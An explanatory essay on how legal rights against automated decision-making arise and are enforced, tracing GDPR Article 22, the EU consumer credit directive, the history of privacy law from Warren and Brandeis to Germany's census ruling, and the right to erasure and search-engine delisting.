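# How individual rights against automated systems become law and get enforced

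## Rights against automated systems and the steps a new one goes through

Rights against automated systems are legal rights that people hold against the governments and companies that use software to record, score or make decisions about them. The software may refuse a loan, close an account or rank a job application. Such a result is an automated decision, or a solely automated decision if no person had a real part in it. The best-known rule against solely automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, which has applied since May 2018. Laws for single sectors, such as consumer credit, have added other rights.

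### Rights, duties and guidelines

Legal theorists usually describe the structure of a right in terms that the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld developed in the early twentieth century. His central notion is the claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* says that one party has a claim that another do something if and only if the other has a duty to the first to do it. For example, an employee has a claim to her wages because her employer has a duty to her in particular to pay them.

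A remedy is what a court or regulator can order when someone breaks a duty, such as a fresh decision, compensation or the deletion of a file. Hohfeld's definition does not mention remedies, and philosophers disagree about how closely rights and remedies are connected. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz accepted that the law concerns itself mainly with rights it will enforce or remedy, but he thought that including powers of enforcement in the definition distorts the idea of a right in general. A claim without a remedy gets nothing for someone who has just lost an account or a loan, so in what follows a legal right means a claim that one party holds against another, with a remedy if the other party breaks the duty.

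A company can have a legal duty that the people affected cannot invoke. Article 18 of the EU's consumer credit directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), contains both a right and a duty with no matching right. Paragraph 8 gives a consumer the right to obtain human intervention from a lender that used automated processing to assess her creditworthiness. Paragraph 4 requires the lender to document its assessment procedures and keep the information it relied on. Those records might help a refused applicant a good deal, but the paragraph gives her no right to see them. If the lender keeps no records, it is up to a supervisor to act.

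An ethics guideline is weaker still, because it imposes no legal duty and a refused applicant cannot sue under it, though it may shape a later statute. The paper *The right to human decision* lists the African Union, Canada, China, the EU, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among those that have endorsed a right to a human decision, many of them in guidelines on AI ethics. Together the endorsers govern most of the world's population.

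### The family of rights

The rights that people have won or sought against automated systems are these:

- Notice: to learn that an organisation is collecting data about you, or using software to decide about you.
- Access: to obtain the data that an organisation holds about you.
- Explanation: to learn how a system reached its result, in terms you can follow.
- Erasure: to make an organisation delete data about you.
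- Contestation: to challenge a decision and have somebody reconsider it.
- Human decision: to have a person decide.

The Institute for Ethics in AI's *From digital rights to international human rights* groups several of these as digital rights and acknowledges a dispute over whether they are also becoming human rights.

A person can have one of these rights without the others. In the United States, a lender that refuses an applicant must send an adverse action notice giving the reasons, but credit law does not require the lender to have a person look at the application again. Even a good explanation does not give someone a way to contest a decision. *Contestable Black Boxes* (2020) points out that explaining how an algorithm reached its output does not show whether the output broke any rule. Someone who wants to contest a decision needs to know the rules it had to satisfy.

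The right to a human decision comes in three forms. Contesting means asking a person to review a machine's decision. Opting out means choosing a human decision-maker beforehand. Exclusion means barring machines from a kind of decision altogether, whatever the person affected would prefer. The primer *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021) proposes all three, as a right to have a person review a decision, a right to refuse interaction with an AI system where it could harm human dignity, and a duty on states to reserve some tasks for humans. *A Procedural Right to a Human Judge* (Farooqui, 2026) defends a recent example of exclusion, the right to a human judge.

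Contesting helps only people who find out about the decision and object to it, and opting out helps only those who know in advance that a machine will decide. Exclusion protects people who neither contest nor opt out, but it overrules anyone who would prefer the machine, which makes it a slightly odd sort of right. On the will theory, one of the two main accounts of what rights are for, a right gives its holder control over somebody else's duty, and a defendant who cannot waive a human judge has no such control. Exclusion fits the interest theory better, because that theory requires only that the duty serve the defendant's interests.

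### Article 22 in plain words

Article 22 of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) descends from a 1978 French law, which *Can everyday AI be ethical* (2018) quotes. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The European Commission's *Are there restrictions on the use of automated decision-making?* gives an effect on someone's right to vote as an example of a legal effect, and the refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant one.

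The rule has three exceptions:

- Contract: the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- Law: EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards.
- Explicit consent: the person has expressly agreed.

An organisation that relies on contract or consent must provide safeguards that at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must set the safeguards, which Article 22 does not specify. A decision under any of the exceptions may be based on sensitive data, such as data on health or religion, only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest, and with suitable safeguards in place.

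Much depends on how easily an organisation can qualify for an exception. The Commission's page defines "necessary" strictly, as meaning there is no other way to achieve the same goal. A bank that meets this test or obtains valid consent may let its software decide alone, leaving the customer to contest the decision.

Lawyers have also disagreed about the opening words of Article 22 of the GDPR. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) reads them on their face as a broad opt-out. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* describes them as a prohibition in principle, the reading that the EU's Court of Justice adopted in 2023. Under an opt-out, an organisation may let software decide until somebody objects, whereas under a prohibition it needs an exception before the software decides about anyone.

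### Five steps

A new right goes through proposal, recognition, interpretation, enforcement and revision, roughly in that order. Courts sometimes recognise a right that no legislator proposed, and a revision is often a proposal for something new.

A proposal begins with a harm that people can describe and a suggested remedy. Ideally, it becomes a text precise enough to adopt, which states who holds the right, who owes the duty and which decisions are covered. Many proposals stay vague. Huq wrote in 2020 that no jurisdiction had precisely defined or clearly justified the right to a human decision. He tested four possible justifications, found none sufficient in general, and argued instead for a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". Other proposals are non-binding by design. Yuval Shany, a professor of international law who has drawn up seven principles for a possible international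 AI bill of human rights, recommends informal norms at this stage.

Recognition is the step at which a bill or a claimant's case becomes binding law. In 2016, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court held in *State v. Loomis* that a risk score may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. The court relied on due process, the US constitutional guarantee of notice and a fair hearing before the state takes away liberty or property. Bills can fail at this step, or gain exceptions needed to win a majority. EU directives can also be delayed, because each member state must write them into national law and states are often late. Regulations such as the GDPR avoid this delay because they apply directly in every member state.

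Statutes leave some words open, and courts and regulators interpret them through judgments and guidance. Guidance can come before a law applies, as it did when European data protection regulators adopted the Article 29 Data Protection Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) before the GDPR applied. A narrow reading can leave a right with almost nothing to cover. If an employee's signature were enough to mean that a decision was not "solely" automated, a company could avoid Article 22 by rubber-stamping, where a person formally approves a machine's output without examining it. This is why meaningful human involvement matters, meaning review by a person with the authority, information and time to change the result.

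Enforcement produces orders, fines and payments. It needs a person who knows that something happened, some evidence, and a body with the power to act. It often fails for lack of evidence, because the organisation that made the decision usually holds the records. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes how six Uber drivers used their access rights to find out how the platform's systems matched, priced and rated them. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber, and the ride-hailing company Ola in a similar case, to disclose specified data and meaningful information about certain automated systems. In a related case, four drivers challenged the closure of their accounts. Uber lost against three of them because it had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the automated result. If these three had been required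 to prove what happened inside Uber, they might well have lost.

When lawmakers revise a right, they draw on experience with the rule and respond to pressure from people who find it too costly or too weak. The amended right may be wider or narrower, and it can lose much of its force while keeping its name. Britain has already replaced Article 22 in its own version of the GDPR with new Articles 22A to 22D, as Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* records. In the EU, the Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, on 19 November 2025. Turki reports that under the proposal, the fact that a human could make the decision would no longer be enough by itself to show that automation was unnecessary.

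The change is not yet settled. In March 2026 the digital rights network EDRi found that a draft compromise among member states appeared to have dropped the changes to Article 22's structure, and welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks cannot begin until the European Parliament also has a position. It had none when Rijo (2026) described the file in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, and by then more than 1,000 amendments had been tabled in Parliament.

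### A refused loan, step by step

Suppose that in late November 2026 a woman asks an online bank for €10,000 to buy a car. Software gives her a score below the bank's threshold, and the refusal arrives within a minute. Recital 71 of the GDPR (Official Journal of the European Union, 2016) gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of what Article 22 covers. She may also be able to use Article 18 of the consumer credit directive. The directive's history shows what an applicant can demand at each step a new right goes through.

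The Commission proposed the directive on 30 June 2021, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. While it was only a proposal, it gave an applicant no rights against a lender. She could lobby members of the European Parliament or her own government, or support a consumer association that did. She could still rely on Article 22 against the lender.

Recognition came in October 2023, when the EU adopted the directive. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023), member states had until 20 November 2025 to pass national rules and had to apply them from 20 November 2026, almost five and a half years after the proposal. She now makes her demands to the bank. It must tell her of the refusal without delay, and tell her that the assessment rests on automated processing, that she can have a human assessment, and how to contest the decision. If she asks, it must clearly explain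 the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing, and let her give her own view. She can also request a review of both the assessment and the decision.

Her rights under Article 18 depend on where she lives. In Austria, a new consumer credit act brings the directive into force on time, according to the trade association Handelsverband (2026) in *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie*. Spain had not adapted its law by early October, when the news site Qué! (2026) reported in *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar el crédito al consumo* that Brussels had given it two months to do so. A directive binds states, so until Spain legislates, an applicant there cannot enforce Article 18 against a private bank. Her complaint about the delay is against the Spanish state. Article 22 of the GDPR still protects her, because the GDPR applies without national legislation.

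If the bank replies that an employee approved the refusal, she would have to argue under Article 22 that the employee merely rubber-stamped it. She can demand the data used and information about the system's logic from the bank, and ask a national court to rule on whether the employee had a real part in the decision. The court can refer the question to the Court of Justice, which has already held that a credit agency's score can itself be the automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. She can avoid most of this dispute under the directive, which covers any assessment that "involves" automated processing, even if a person made the final decision. However, the directive does not settle how thorough the bank's review must be.

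She will do better in that review if she knows the rules the assessment had to follow. Article 18 requires the bank to use relevant and accurate information on her income, expenses and other economic circumstances. The bank may not use sensitive data, use social networks as an external source, or rely on her credit history alone. She can contest a breach of any of these rules, and a description of the scoring formula might never reveal such a breach.

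If the bank ignores her, or the reviewer merely repeats the score, she can ask her country's data protection authority to investigate a breach of the GDPR and order the bank to comply, or she can sue the bank for an order and compensation. For a breach of the credit rules, she can go to the authorities and courts that her national act designates. She can get a proper second review this way, but they are unlikely to order the loan itself. Article 18 allows a lender to grant credit only when the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay, so a reviewer who finds the score sound has to refuse her again.

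Revision could change her position without her hearing of it. If the Commission's version of the Digital Omnibus passed, she could no longer defeat the bank's use of the contract exception just by showing that a loan officer could have made the decision. Her right to human intervention under Article 18 of the consumer credit directive would survive, because the directive is a separate law and is not among those that Rijo lists in the member states' text. Someone rejected by a landlord's screening software may have no second law to fall back on. The directive is due for its own review by 20 November 2029, when lenders and consumer groups can both press the Commission to rewrite Article 18.

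## How privacy became a legal right

The EU's consumer credit directive took less than six years to get from proposal to application. The right to privacy took far longer, partly because it began as a law review article rather than as a bill or a court claim.

### An article against the gossip press

Warren and Brandeis (1890), in *The Right to Privacy*, complained that newspapers had turned gossip into a trade and that new cameras could photograph people without their knowledge. Both were Boston lawyers, and Brandeis later became a Supreme Court justice. They wanted judges to give victims a remedy without waiting for legislation, so they had to show that the common law, which judges build up case by case, already contained a right to privacy.

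Warren and Brandeis argued for a right to privacy by showing where other areas of law fell short. Defamation law protected only reputation, so it did not help someone a newspaper had embarrassed without lowering her standing. Contract law could stop a photographer from selling a customer's portrait, because a court could infer a promise from their dealings, but it could not stop a stranger with a hidden camera, who had promised nothing. Courts had long let the writer of a letter prevent its publication, but property law did not fully explain these rulings, because courts protected worthless letters as readily as valuable ones. In *Prince Albert v. Strange*, an English court had even stopped a publisher from describing etchings that Queen Victoria and Prince Albert had made for their own pleasure. They concluded that the judges had been protecting an "inviolate personality", and that the same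 principle covered a person's face and private life.

Under their proposal, a victim could sue for hurt feelings without proving financial loss, and could sometimes get an injunction. Truth would be no defence. The right would not cover matters of public interest, facts the person had published herself, or most spoken gossip. They declined to fix the line between public and private in advance, because a speech impediment might be a private matter for a shy citizen but a fair subject for comment in a candidate for Congress.

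Later research has ruled out the popular story that press coverage of Warren's daughter's wedding provoked the article, according to *Prosser's Privacy Law* (Richards and Solove, 2010).

### New York refuses, Georgia accepts

California passed a law in 1899 against publishing portraits without written consent, but it had little effect and the state repealed it in 1915. The first big test came in New York, where a flour company had put the face of Abigail Roberson, a minor, on about 25,000 advertising prints without asking her. Shops and saloons displayed them under the words "Flour of the Family". People who recognised her jeered, and she took to her bed with nervous shock. She sued for $15,000 and an injunction.

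In *Roberson v. Rochester Folding Box Co* (1902), the New York Court of Appeals rejected Roberson's claim by four votes to three. Chief Judge Parker could find no trace of a right to privacy before 1890. He also feared that if the law protected people against pictures, it would have to protect them against written descriptions, then spoken remarks, then insults, and the courts would face a flood of cases, some of them absurd. He added that the legislature could forbid the use of a person's picture in advertising without causing this trouble, because a statute would apply only to the cases it named.

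The legislature did almost exactly that. Herrick's *A Historical Retrospective on New York's Right of Privacy Law* describes a *New York Times* editorial and a public outcry after the judgment. The new act became law just over nine months after Roberson lost, on 6 April 1903, a date that Ingraham, a New York judge, gave in a later case about its constitutionality. The act made it a crime to use a living person's name, portrait or picture for advertising or trade without written consent, and it let the person sue for an injunction and damages. In *Binns v. Vitagraph Co. of America* (1913), the state's highest court read the act narrowly because it was partly criminal. The section on lawsuits, now New York Civil Rights Law's *Action for Injunction and for Damages* (2024), has since grown to cover a person's likeness and voice, but it has never given anyone a claim against the gossip columns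 that annoyed Warren and Brandeis.

Paolo Pavesich, an artist in Atlanta, had a similar complaint. An insurance company had printed his photograph in a newspaper advertisement beside one of a sickly, badly dressed man, with a caption in which Pavesich appeared to praise his policies, though he had none. The Supreme Court of Georgia, in *Pavesich v. New England Life Insurance Co.* (1905), unanimously held that he could sue and did not need to prove any particular loss.

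The two courts disagreed about what a judge may do when there is no precedent. Parker looked for a clear common-law principle that governed the case and found none. Justice Cobb of Georgia agreed that judges must leave a case that is new in principle to the legislature, but he thought this case was new only in its facts. He found the principle in natural law and in the constitutional guarantee of liberty, which he took to include a right to withdraw from public view. He held that free speech and a free press limited this right, and that a person could waive it, though a waiver for one purpose did not cover others. That last idea reappeared in the first computer privacy rules almost seventy years later.

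### Prosser's four torts

Other states followed slowly. By 1940 courts in twelve states had recognised the right and two more had statutes, according to Richards and Solove. Most of the early cases concerned advertising. Claims closer to the original worry came later. In 1927 Kentucky's highest court ruled for a doctor after a creditor put up a sign saying the doctor owed $49.67.

William Prosser, then the country's leading scholar of torts (civil wrongs for which a victim can sue), put the cases in order. In a 1960 article he divided privacy into four torts, which let a person sue over:

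- Intrusion: prying into her private affairs or solitude.
- Disclosure: publicising embarrassing private facts about her.
- False light: publicity that gives a false impression of her.
- Appropriation: using her name or likeness for someone else's advantage.

Prosser distrusted the right to privacy even as he organised it, because he worried that claimants were using it to get around safeguards for the press, such as the defence of truth, that defamation law had acquired over centuries. He then wrote his four categories into the Second Restatement of Torts, a summary of American law that most judges still consult on privacy. Richards and Solove credit him with making the right respectable, but they also blame him for stopping it from developing.

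The disclosure tort, the closest of the four privacy torts to what Warren and Brandeis wanted, conflicts with the constitutional protection of free speech. Neil Richards argues in *The Limits of Torts Privacy* that free speech should win that conflict virtually every time. The torts were also weak against ordinary record-keeping. Suppose a firm collects a woman's job history and late payments and sells the file to one lender. The firm has not publicised anything, the file may be accurate, and nobody has used her face to sell a product. She would struggle to sue under any of the four torts, yet the lender might refuse her a loan because of the file.

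### Data banks and fair information practices

By the 1960s governments and companies were moving such files onto computers. In *Privacy and Freedom* (1967), Alan Westin, a law professor at Columbia University, defined privacy as people's claim to decide for themselves when, how and to what extent others learn about them. This definition suited the problem because it meant a person could lose privacy even if nobody published anything.

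In 1972 Elliot Richardson, who ran the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW), set up a committee on automated files in response to growing concern about them. Most members did not think the matter urgent when they first met, but they changed their minds after hearing more than 100 witnesses. Their 1973 report, *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, concluded that computers made it much easier for record-keeping systems to affect people than for people to affect the systems.

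The committee proposed a code of fair information practice with five principles:

- No organisation may keep a secret system of personal records.
- People must be able to find out what a record holds about them and how the organisation uses it.
- People must be able to stop information collected for one purpose from serving another without their consent.
- People must be able to correct or amend a record.
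- Organisations must make sure that the data are reliable for their intended use, and take precautions against misuse.

Gellman (2014) credits the committee with inventing fair information practices, although it had studied similar reports from Canada, Britain and Sweden. Most of the rights to notice, access and correction in later data protection laws go back to these ideas. The code would also have let people contest the accuracy, completeness and relevance of the data about them. It would not have let them contest a decision based on that data or ask for a person to make it, so it would not have helped someone whom a computer refused on the basis of an accurate file.

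### The Privacy Act and its remedies

Congress passed the Privacy Act in 1974, about a year and a half after the report and in the aftermath of Watergate. Creative Computing (1976), a magazine for computer hobbyists, explained that the act required federal agencies to tell people why they were asking for information and whether an answer was compulsory. People could also inspect their records, get copies and have errors corrected.

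The committee had proposed a much broader code, which would have covered every automated personal data system, public or private, and let people bring class actions and recover actual, liquidated (fixed in advance) and punitive damages. The act covered federal agencies and left companies to separate laws, such as the credit reporting statute of 1970.

The Privacy Act's remedies have also proved hard to use. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Overview of the Privacy Act of 1974* lists four kinds of lawsuit: two that can force an agency to open or amend a record, and two for damages. Agencies can exempt some systems of records from access and amendment. To get damages, a person must show that the agency's violation was "intentional or willful" and that it harmed her, so careless handling of a file is not enough.

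The courts then narrowed damages further. In *Doe v. Chao* (2004), a man sued after the Labor Department disclosed his Social Security number, the identifier whose spread had worried the 1973 committee. He said the disclosure had distressed him but offered no corroboration. The U.S. Supreme Court held that he had to prove actual damages to receive even the statutory minimum of $1,000.

In *FAA v. Cooper* (2012) the Court decided what counts as actual damages under the Privacy Act. *Damages for Privacy Act Violations* describes how Cooper, a pilot, told the Social Security Administration that he had HIV in order to claim disability benefits, but hid it from the aviation regulator. The regulator's parent, the Department of Transportation, caught him by comparing records with the Social Security Administration. Cooper sued over the sharing of his file, claiming humiliation and emotional distress,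 and lost because the Court held that the act compensates only financial loss. Someone whose medical secrets the government had unlawfully shared could therefore prove real distress and still receive no damages under the act. In 1905, Pavesich had been able to recover for an insulting advertisement without proving any loss.

Other routes are mostly closed too. Several federal appeals courts have held that the act rules out constitutional damages suits against individual officials over the same records. Some claimants do win. Salem Press cites a 2014 case over a corrupt hiring scheme at the Justice Department. The case cost the government more than $500,000 in damages and legal fees, but few people have that kind of evidence about what officials did with their files.

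### A census boycott and a constitutional right

West Germany reached a stronger right by a different route. Its parliament unanimously passed a census act (Rouvroy and Poullet 2009, *The Right to Informational Self-Determination and the Value of Self-Development*). Officials were to ask residents for their names, addresses, religion, education, occupation and housing (Federal Constitutional Court, *Decision on the constitutionality of the 1983 Census Act*). Many people objected, and a boycott movement formed. Some citizens complained directly to the constitutional court, as German law allows. The judges suspended the census on 13 April 1983, two weeks before it was due to begin (Deutschlandmuseum, *Stop the census! Badge*).

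The Federal Constitutional Court held in its final ruling, *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983), that individuals may in principle decide for themselves on the disclosure and use of their personal data, a right it called informational self-determination. The German constitution does not mention this right, so the judges derived it from the free development of personality and human dignity, much as Cobb had derived privacy from liberty. They reasoned that people who cannot tell who knows what about them may stop exercising other freedoms, such as the freedom to protest.

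The state may still demand data if an overriding public interest justifies it and a sufficiently clear statute provides for it. The complainants won only in part. The court objected mainly to passing census data to other authorities before anonymising them, and the government held a modified census in 1987. Still, Germans could now challenge any law that made them hand over data, and the state had to justify the law. Garnett points out in *Informational self-determination and the semantics of personality* that the judgment also gave a constitutional basis to data protection laws, which had begun with the state of Hesse in 1970. An ordinary parliamentary majority could therefore no longer abolish that protection outright.

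### Three explanations of how rights arise

In 1998 the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink proposed a "life cycle" for international norms. Campaigners, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, persuade a few states to adopt a norm. Once about a third of states have done so, the rest follow quickly, partly to look respectable, and eventually people take the norm for granted. The spread of the right to privacy among American states fits this pattern rather well, although they are not countries. Fourteen of the 48 states, or 29%, recognised the right in 1940. On Prosser's count, the number of states whose courts had recognised it rose from twelve in 1940 to 26 in 1960. The match may be a coincidence, and judges can follow precedent without wanting to look respectable. The theory also explains little about how the right changed as it spread. Warren and Brandeis campaigned against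 gossip, but most early claimants won control over advertising.

Charles Epp, a scholar of law and politics, argued in *The Rights Revolution* (1998) that sympathetic judges and good constitutional texts are not enough, and that people also need organisations, lawyers and money to bring case after case. His argument does not explain well how privacy became a legal right. Roberson sued through her guardian and Pavesich sued over his own picture, apparently without a campaign behind either of them, and the 1973 principles came from a government committee. Even the census complainants, who had associations on their side, needed only one case. The argument explains what happened afterwards much better, as might be expected, since Epp's subject was sustained change in the courts. A lawyer has little reason to take a Privacy Act case if the client can prove only distress. The 1973 committee seems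 to have anticipated this problem, because it proposed class actions, punitive damages and legal fees for people who won.

Philip Alston, an international lawyer, worried instead that too many weak rights would devalue the established ones. In a 1984 article he complained that United Nations bodies were proclaiming new human rights, including a right to tourism, with too little scrutiny, and he proposed a formal procedure for vetting them. Parker and Prosser had similar fears about privacy, and the disclosure tort partly bears them out, since it offered more protection than free speech allows. But lawmakers did not rush. The New York legislature acted twelve years after Warren and Brandeis's article, and in response to a specific abuse. The German court announced a broad right, but it attached conditions and immediately applied the right to a statute.

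A right to a human decision, which many governments have endorsed only in guidelines, looks more vulnerable to Alston's criticism than the right to privacy. The debate over privacy included a specific dispute over the use of a girl's face on a flour poster.

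## How the right to erasure was won and how it works in practice

The American committee that drew up fair information practices in 1973 wanted people to be able to correct errors in their records. Its code did much less for someone whose record was accurate but twenty years old. The right to erasure covers some of those cases.

### The case for forgetting

French lawyers used the term *droit à l'oubli* (roughly, a right to be forgotten) long before the internet. They usually trace it to a 1965 dispute in which a former mistress of the serial killer Henri Landru sued over a Claude Chabrol film that portrayed her. She lost because she had already published her memoirs. The term came to stand mostly for the interests of people with old convictions who had served their sentences and did not want newspapers to revive their names. In 2010 the French government persuaded several websites to sign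 a charter on digital forgetting, but Google and Facebook did not sign.

Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, an Austrian legal scholar, explained in a 2007 working paper, *Useful Void*, and then in his book *Delete* (2009) how computers made remembering easier than forgetting. For most of history, he argued, remembering took effort, so people kept a few things and forgot the rest. With cheap storage and search, choosing what to delete now takes more time than keeping everything. One of his examples was Andrew Feldmar, a Vancouver psychotherapist whom a US border guard turned away after finding an online article in which Feldmar mentioned taking LSD in the 1960s. Mayer-Schönberger doubted that legal rights would help much on their own, since few people go to court over their data. He wanted software to ask for an expiry date whenever someone saved a file, and to delete the file on that date.

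The European Commission chose a legal right anyway. Its draft of the GDPR, published on 25 January 2012, contained an Article 17 headed "Right to be forgotten and to erasure". The EU's 1995 data protection directive already let people demand the erasure of data processed in breach of its rules. The draft added a list of grounds for erasure, and a duty on anyone who had published the data to take reasonable steps to tell others using it about the erasure request. Parliament and the member states negotiated the text for four years, and a Spanish lawyer's case reached court before they finished.

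### An old auction notice

In 1998 the newspaper La Vanguardia printed two notices of a property auction to recover social security debts, naming Mario Costeja González as the owner. In 2010 a Google search for his name still brought them up, although he had settled the matter years before. He complained to the Spanish data protection authority about both the newspaper and Google. *Google Spain SL, Google Inc. v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos* (2014), the eventual judgment of the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), records that the authority rejected the complaint against La Vanguardia, because a ministry had ordered the notices to attract bidders, but ordered Google to withdraw the data from its index. Google challenged the order in Spain's National High Court, which asked the CJEU how to apply the 1995 directive to search engines, which the directive did not anticipate.

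Kulk and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2014), in *Google Spain v. Gonzáles*, set out the Court's reasons why Google could be a defendant. Indexing a page that contains personal data counts as processing that data, even if the data is already public and the search engine does not change it. Google is responsible for this processing because it decides why and how to do it. EU law applies to the American parent company because its Spanish subsidiary sells the advertising that goes with the searches.

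The notices were true and their publication was lawful, but the Court held that processing accurate data can become unlawful over time, once the data is no longer relevant to the purpose of the processing. It also thought a list of results for a person's name was more intrusive than any one page on the list, because anyone who searches the name gets a profile of the person. A person could therefore ask the search company to remove a link from the results for her name (known as delisting) without proving that the link had harmed her. As a rule, her rights would override the company's economic interest and the public's interest in finding the page by her name, unless there were particular reasons to keep the link, such as her role in public life.

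Most of this law dated from the 1990s, including the authorities' power to order erasure. The Court made it easier to get a remedy by applying the law to search companies, which could easily comply. A person asks the company first and, if it refuses, goes to the competent authorities, according to the CJEU's press release, *Judgment in Case C-131/12* (2014). Google opened a web form for requests on 29 May 2014, sixteen days after the judgment, and received more than 188,000 by the end of the year. By the time the GDPR applied in May 2018, the total had passed 680,000.

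### Article 17

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to erasure against any organisation that the regulation covers. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which the national authorities coordinate their work, lists the six grounds in its *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). A person needs only one of them:

- Necessity: the organisation no longer needs the data for the purpose it collected them for.
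- Consent: she withdraws her consent, and the organisation has no other legal basis.
- Objection: she objects successfully to the processing, or objects to direct marketing.
- Unlawfulness: the organisation processed the data unlawfully.
- Legal duty: EU or national law requires the organisation to erase the data.
- Childhood: an online service collected the data from a child on the basis of consent.

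The organisation can refuse to erase data it needs for freedom of expression and information, for a legal obligation or public task, for public health, for archives, research or statistics, or for legal claims. It has one month to respond, which it can extend by two more. If it refuses, it must explain why and tell the person who asked that they can complain.

These exceptions let a bank that has refused someone a loan keep what it needs to defend itself if she sues, and keep her application for some years if it has a legal duty to do so. An organisation with no such duty has weaker grounds for refusing to erase data. The Maltese authority ordered a vehicle insurer to erase the data of someone who had asked for a quotation but never bought a policy, because no legislation required the insurer to keep it.

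### How delisting works

To have a link delisted, a person or their representative submits Google's web form with the addresses of the pages. According to Google's *Requests to delist content under European privacy law*, staff review each request manually, sometimes ask for more information, and email the decision, with a brief explanation if they refuse. They consider whether the page concerns the person's professional life, a past crime or a public position, whether the person wrote it, and whether it is journalism or a government document. For example, Google delisted a 2003 article about a Croatian family's living conditions, but refused a Bulgarian politician's request to remove eleven pages, some of which discussed the politician's allegedly illegal professional practice.

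The CJEU has since clarified when a search engine must remove a link. In *GC and Others v CNIL* (2019), it held that a search engine asked to remove a link to sensitive data, such as someone's religion or criminal conviction, may keep the link only if it is strictly necessary for the public's freedom of information. In *TU and RE v Google* (2022), it held that people who say a page is false must show that it is manifestly inaccurate, but do not need to win a court case against the publisher first.

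Delisting leaves the page online and affects only searches for the person's name, so someone who searches for the address of an auctioned house can still find a notice that names its former owner. Google removes the link from all its European results, and it uses location signals to hide the link from anyone searching in the requester's country, whichever version of the site they use.

The French data protection authority, the CNIL, thought this was too narrow. In 2015 it told Google to delist worldwide, and Google appealed, as Search Engine Land reported. In *Google v CNIL* in September 2019, the CJEU sided mostly with Google. It noted that many countries have no right to delisting or balance it differently against other rights, and it found that EU lawmakers had not chosen to extend the right beyond the Union. A search engine must delist in all member states and must at least seriously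 discourage people in the EU from getting around the block. National authorities can still order worldwide delisting after weighing the rights involved, but without such an order someone searching from New York can still find the link.

By 16 February 2025 Google had received 1,728,375 delisting requests, covering 6,809,234 links. It had delisted 51.3% of the links it had decided on, up from 43.4% in February 2018 (Fortune, 2018), so it must have delisted more than half of the links it decided on in between. New requests rose from about 119,000 in 2019 to 177,000 in 2024, according to Google's weekly totals, and Polskie Radio reports that requests from Poland rose from roughly 13,800 in 2024 to nearly 24,200 in 2025.

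About nine in ten requests since 2016 came from private individuals, and fewer than 2% from politicians or officials. However, *Five Years of the Right to Be Forgotten* found that 1,000 requesters, many of them law firms and reputation managers, accounted for 16% of all requested links. Many refusals have little to do with the public interest. In figures summarised in the law firm Manatt's *Remember the Right to Be Forgotten?* (2018), 24.7% of refusals were for insufficient information and 23.2% were because the name was not found on the page.

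Few people challenge a refusal. Early on, Google had received 32,076 British requests and approved 37% of them, while the UK regulator had handled just over 183 complaints about Google's responses, according to ITPro's *Google refuses to touch 59% of "right to be forgotten" links*. That is roughly one complaint for every hundred refusals, so Google's decision was final in nearly all cases.

### The free-expression objection

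Kulk and Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that the CJEU had neglected freedom of expression. The CJEU held that privacy prevails "as a rule", whereas the European Court of Human Rights, which applies a separate treaty, holds that privacy and free expression deserve equal respect. They pointed out that delisting affects a publisher's ability to reach readers, the public's right to receive information, and arguably the search company's freedom of expression. They also doubted that a search company was the right body to weigh these rights in hard cases. The CJEU's Advocate General had warned in advice to the court before the judgment that delisting on request would amount to censorship by a private party, with no adequate protection for the publisher.

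Defenders of the right can reply that the article stays online and that most of its readers never search for the person by name. The harm the Court identified comes from the profile that a name search produces, and removing one link from that profile restricts much less than removing the article. Requests from public figures can fail, as the Bulgarian politician's did. Courts could not hear 1.7 million cases, so someone else has to make the first decision.

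The reply is fairly convincing about how much speech the right restricts, but less so about the procedure. A company that wrongly refuses a request may have to answer to a regulator, but one that wrongly grants a request may never hear about it, because the publisher usually has no part in the decision. In 2020 the Swedish data protection authority even objected to Google telling site owners which links it had removed, because they could respond by republishing the page elsewhere. Google refuses nearly half of requests, so it does not seem to grant whatever people ask for, but the refusal rate cannot show whether it refuses the right ones.

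European judges have since given free expression more explicit weight, but they have continued to uphold the right to erasure. In *Hurbain v. Belgium* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights went beyond search engines and accepted an order requiring the newspaper Le Soir to anonymise the online archive version of an old article about a driver who had caused a fatal accident.

### Why the United States has a different right

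American courts once recognised something close to the *droit à l'oubli*. In *Melvin v. Reid* (1931) a California court let a woman sue over a film that used her real name and depicted her past as a prostitute and her acquittal for murder. Forty years later the state's supreme court let a man sue a magazine for naming him in connection with an old truck hijacking. Then the US Supreme Court held, in *Cox Broadcasting v. Cohn* (1975), that the First Amendment protects the accurate publication of information from public court records. *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989) strongly protected the publication of truthful information that a newspaper had obtained lawfully. In 2004 California's supreme court accepted that these rulings had undone its decision in the hijacking case.

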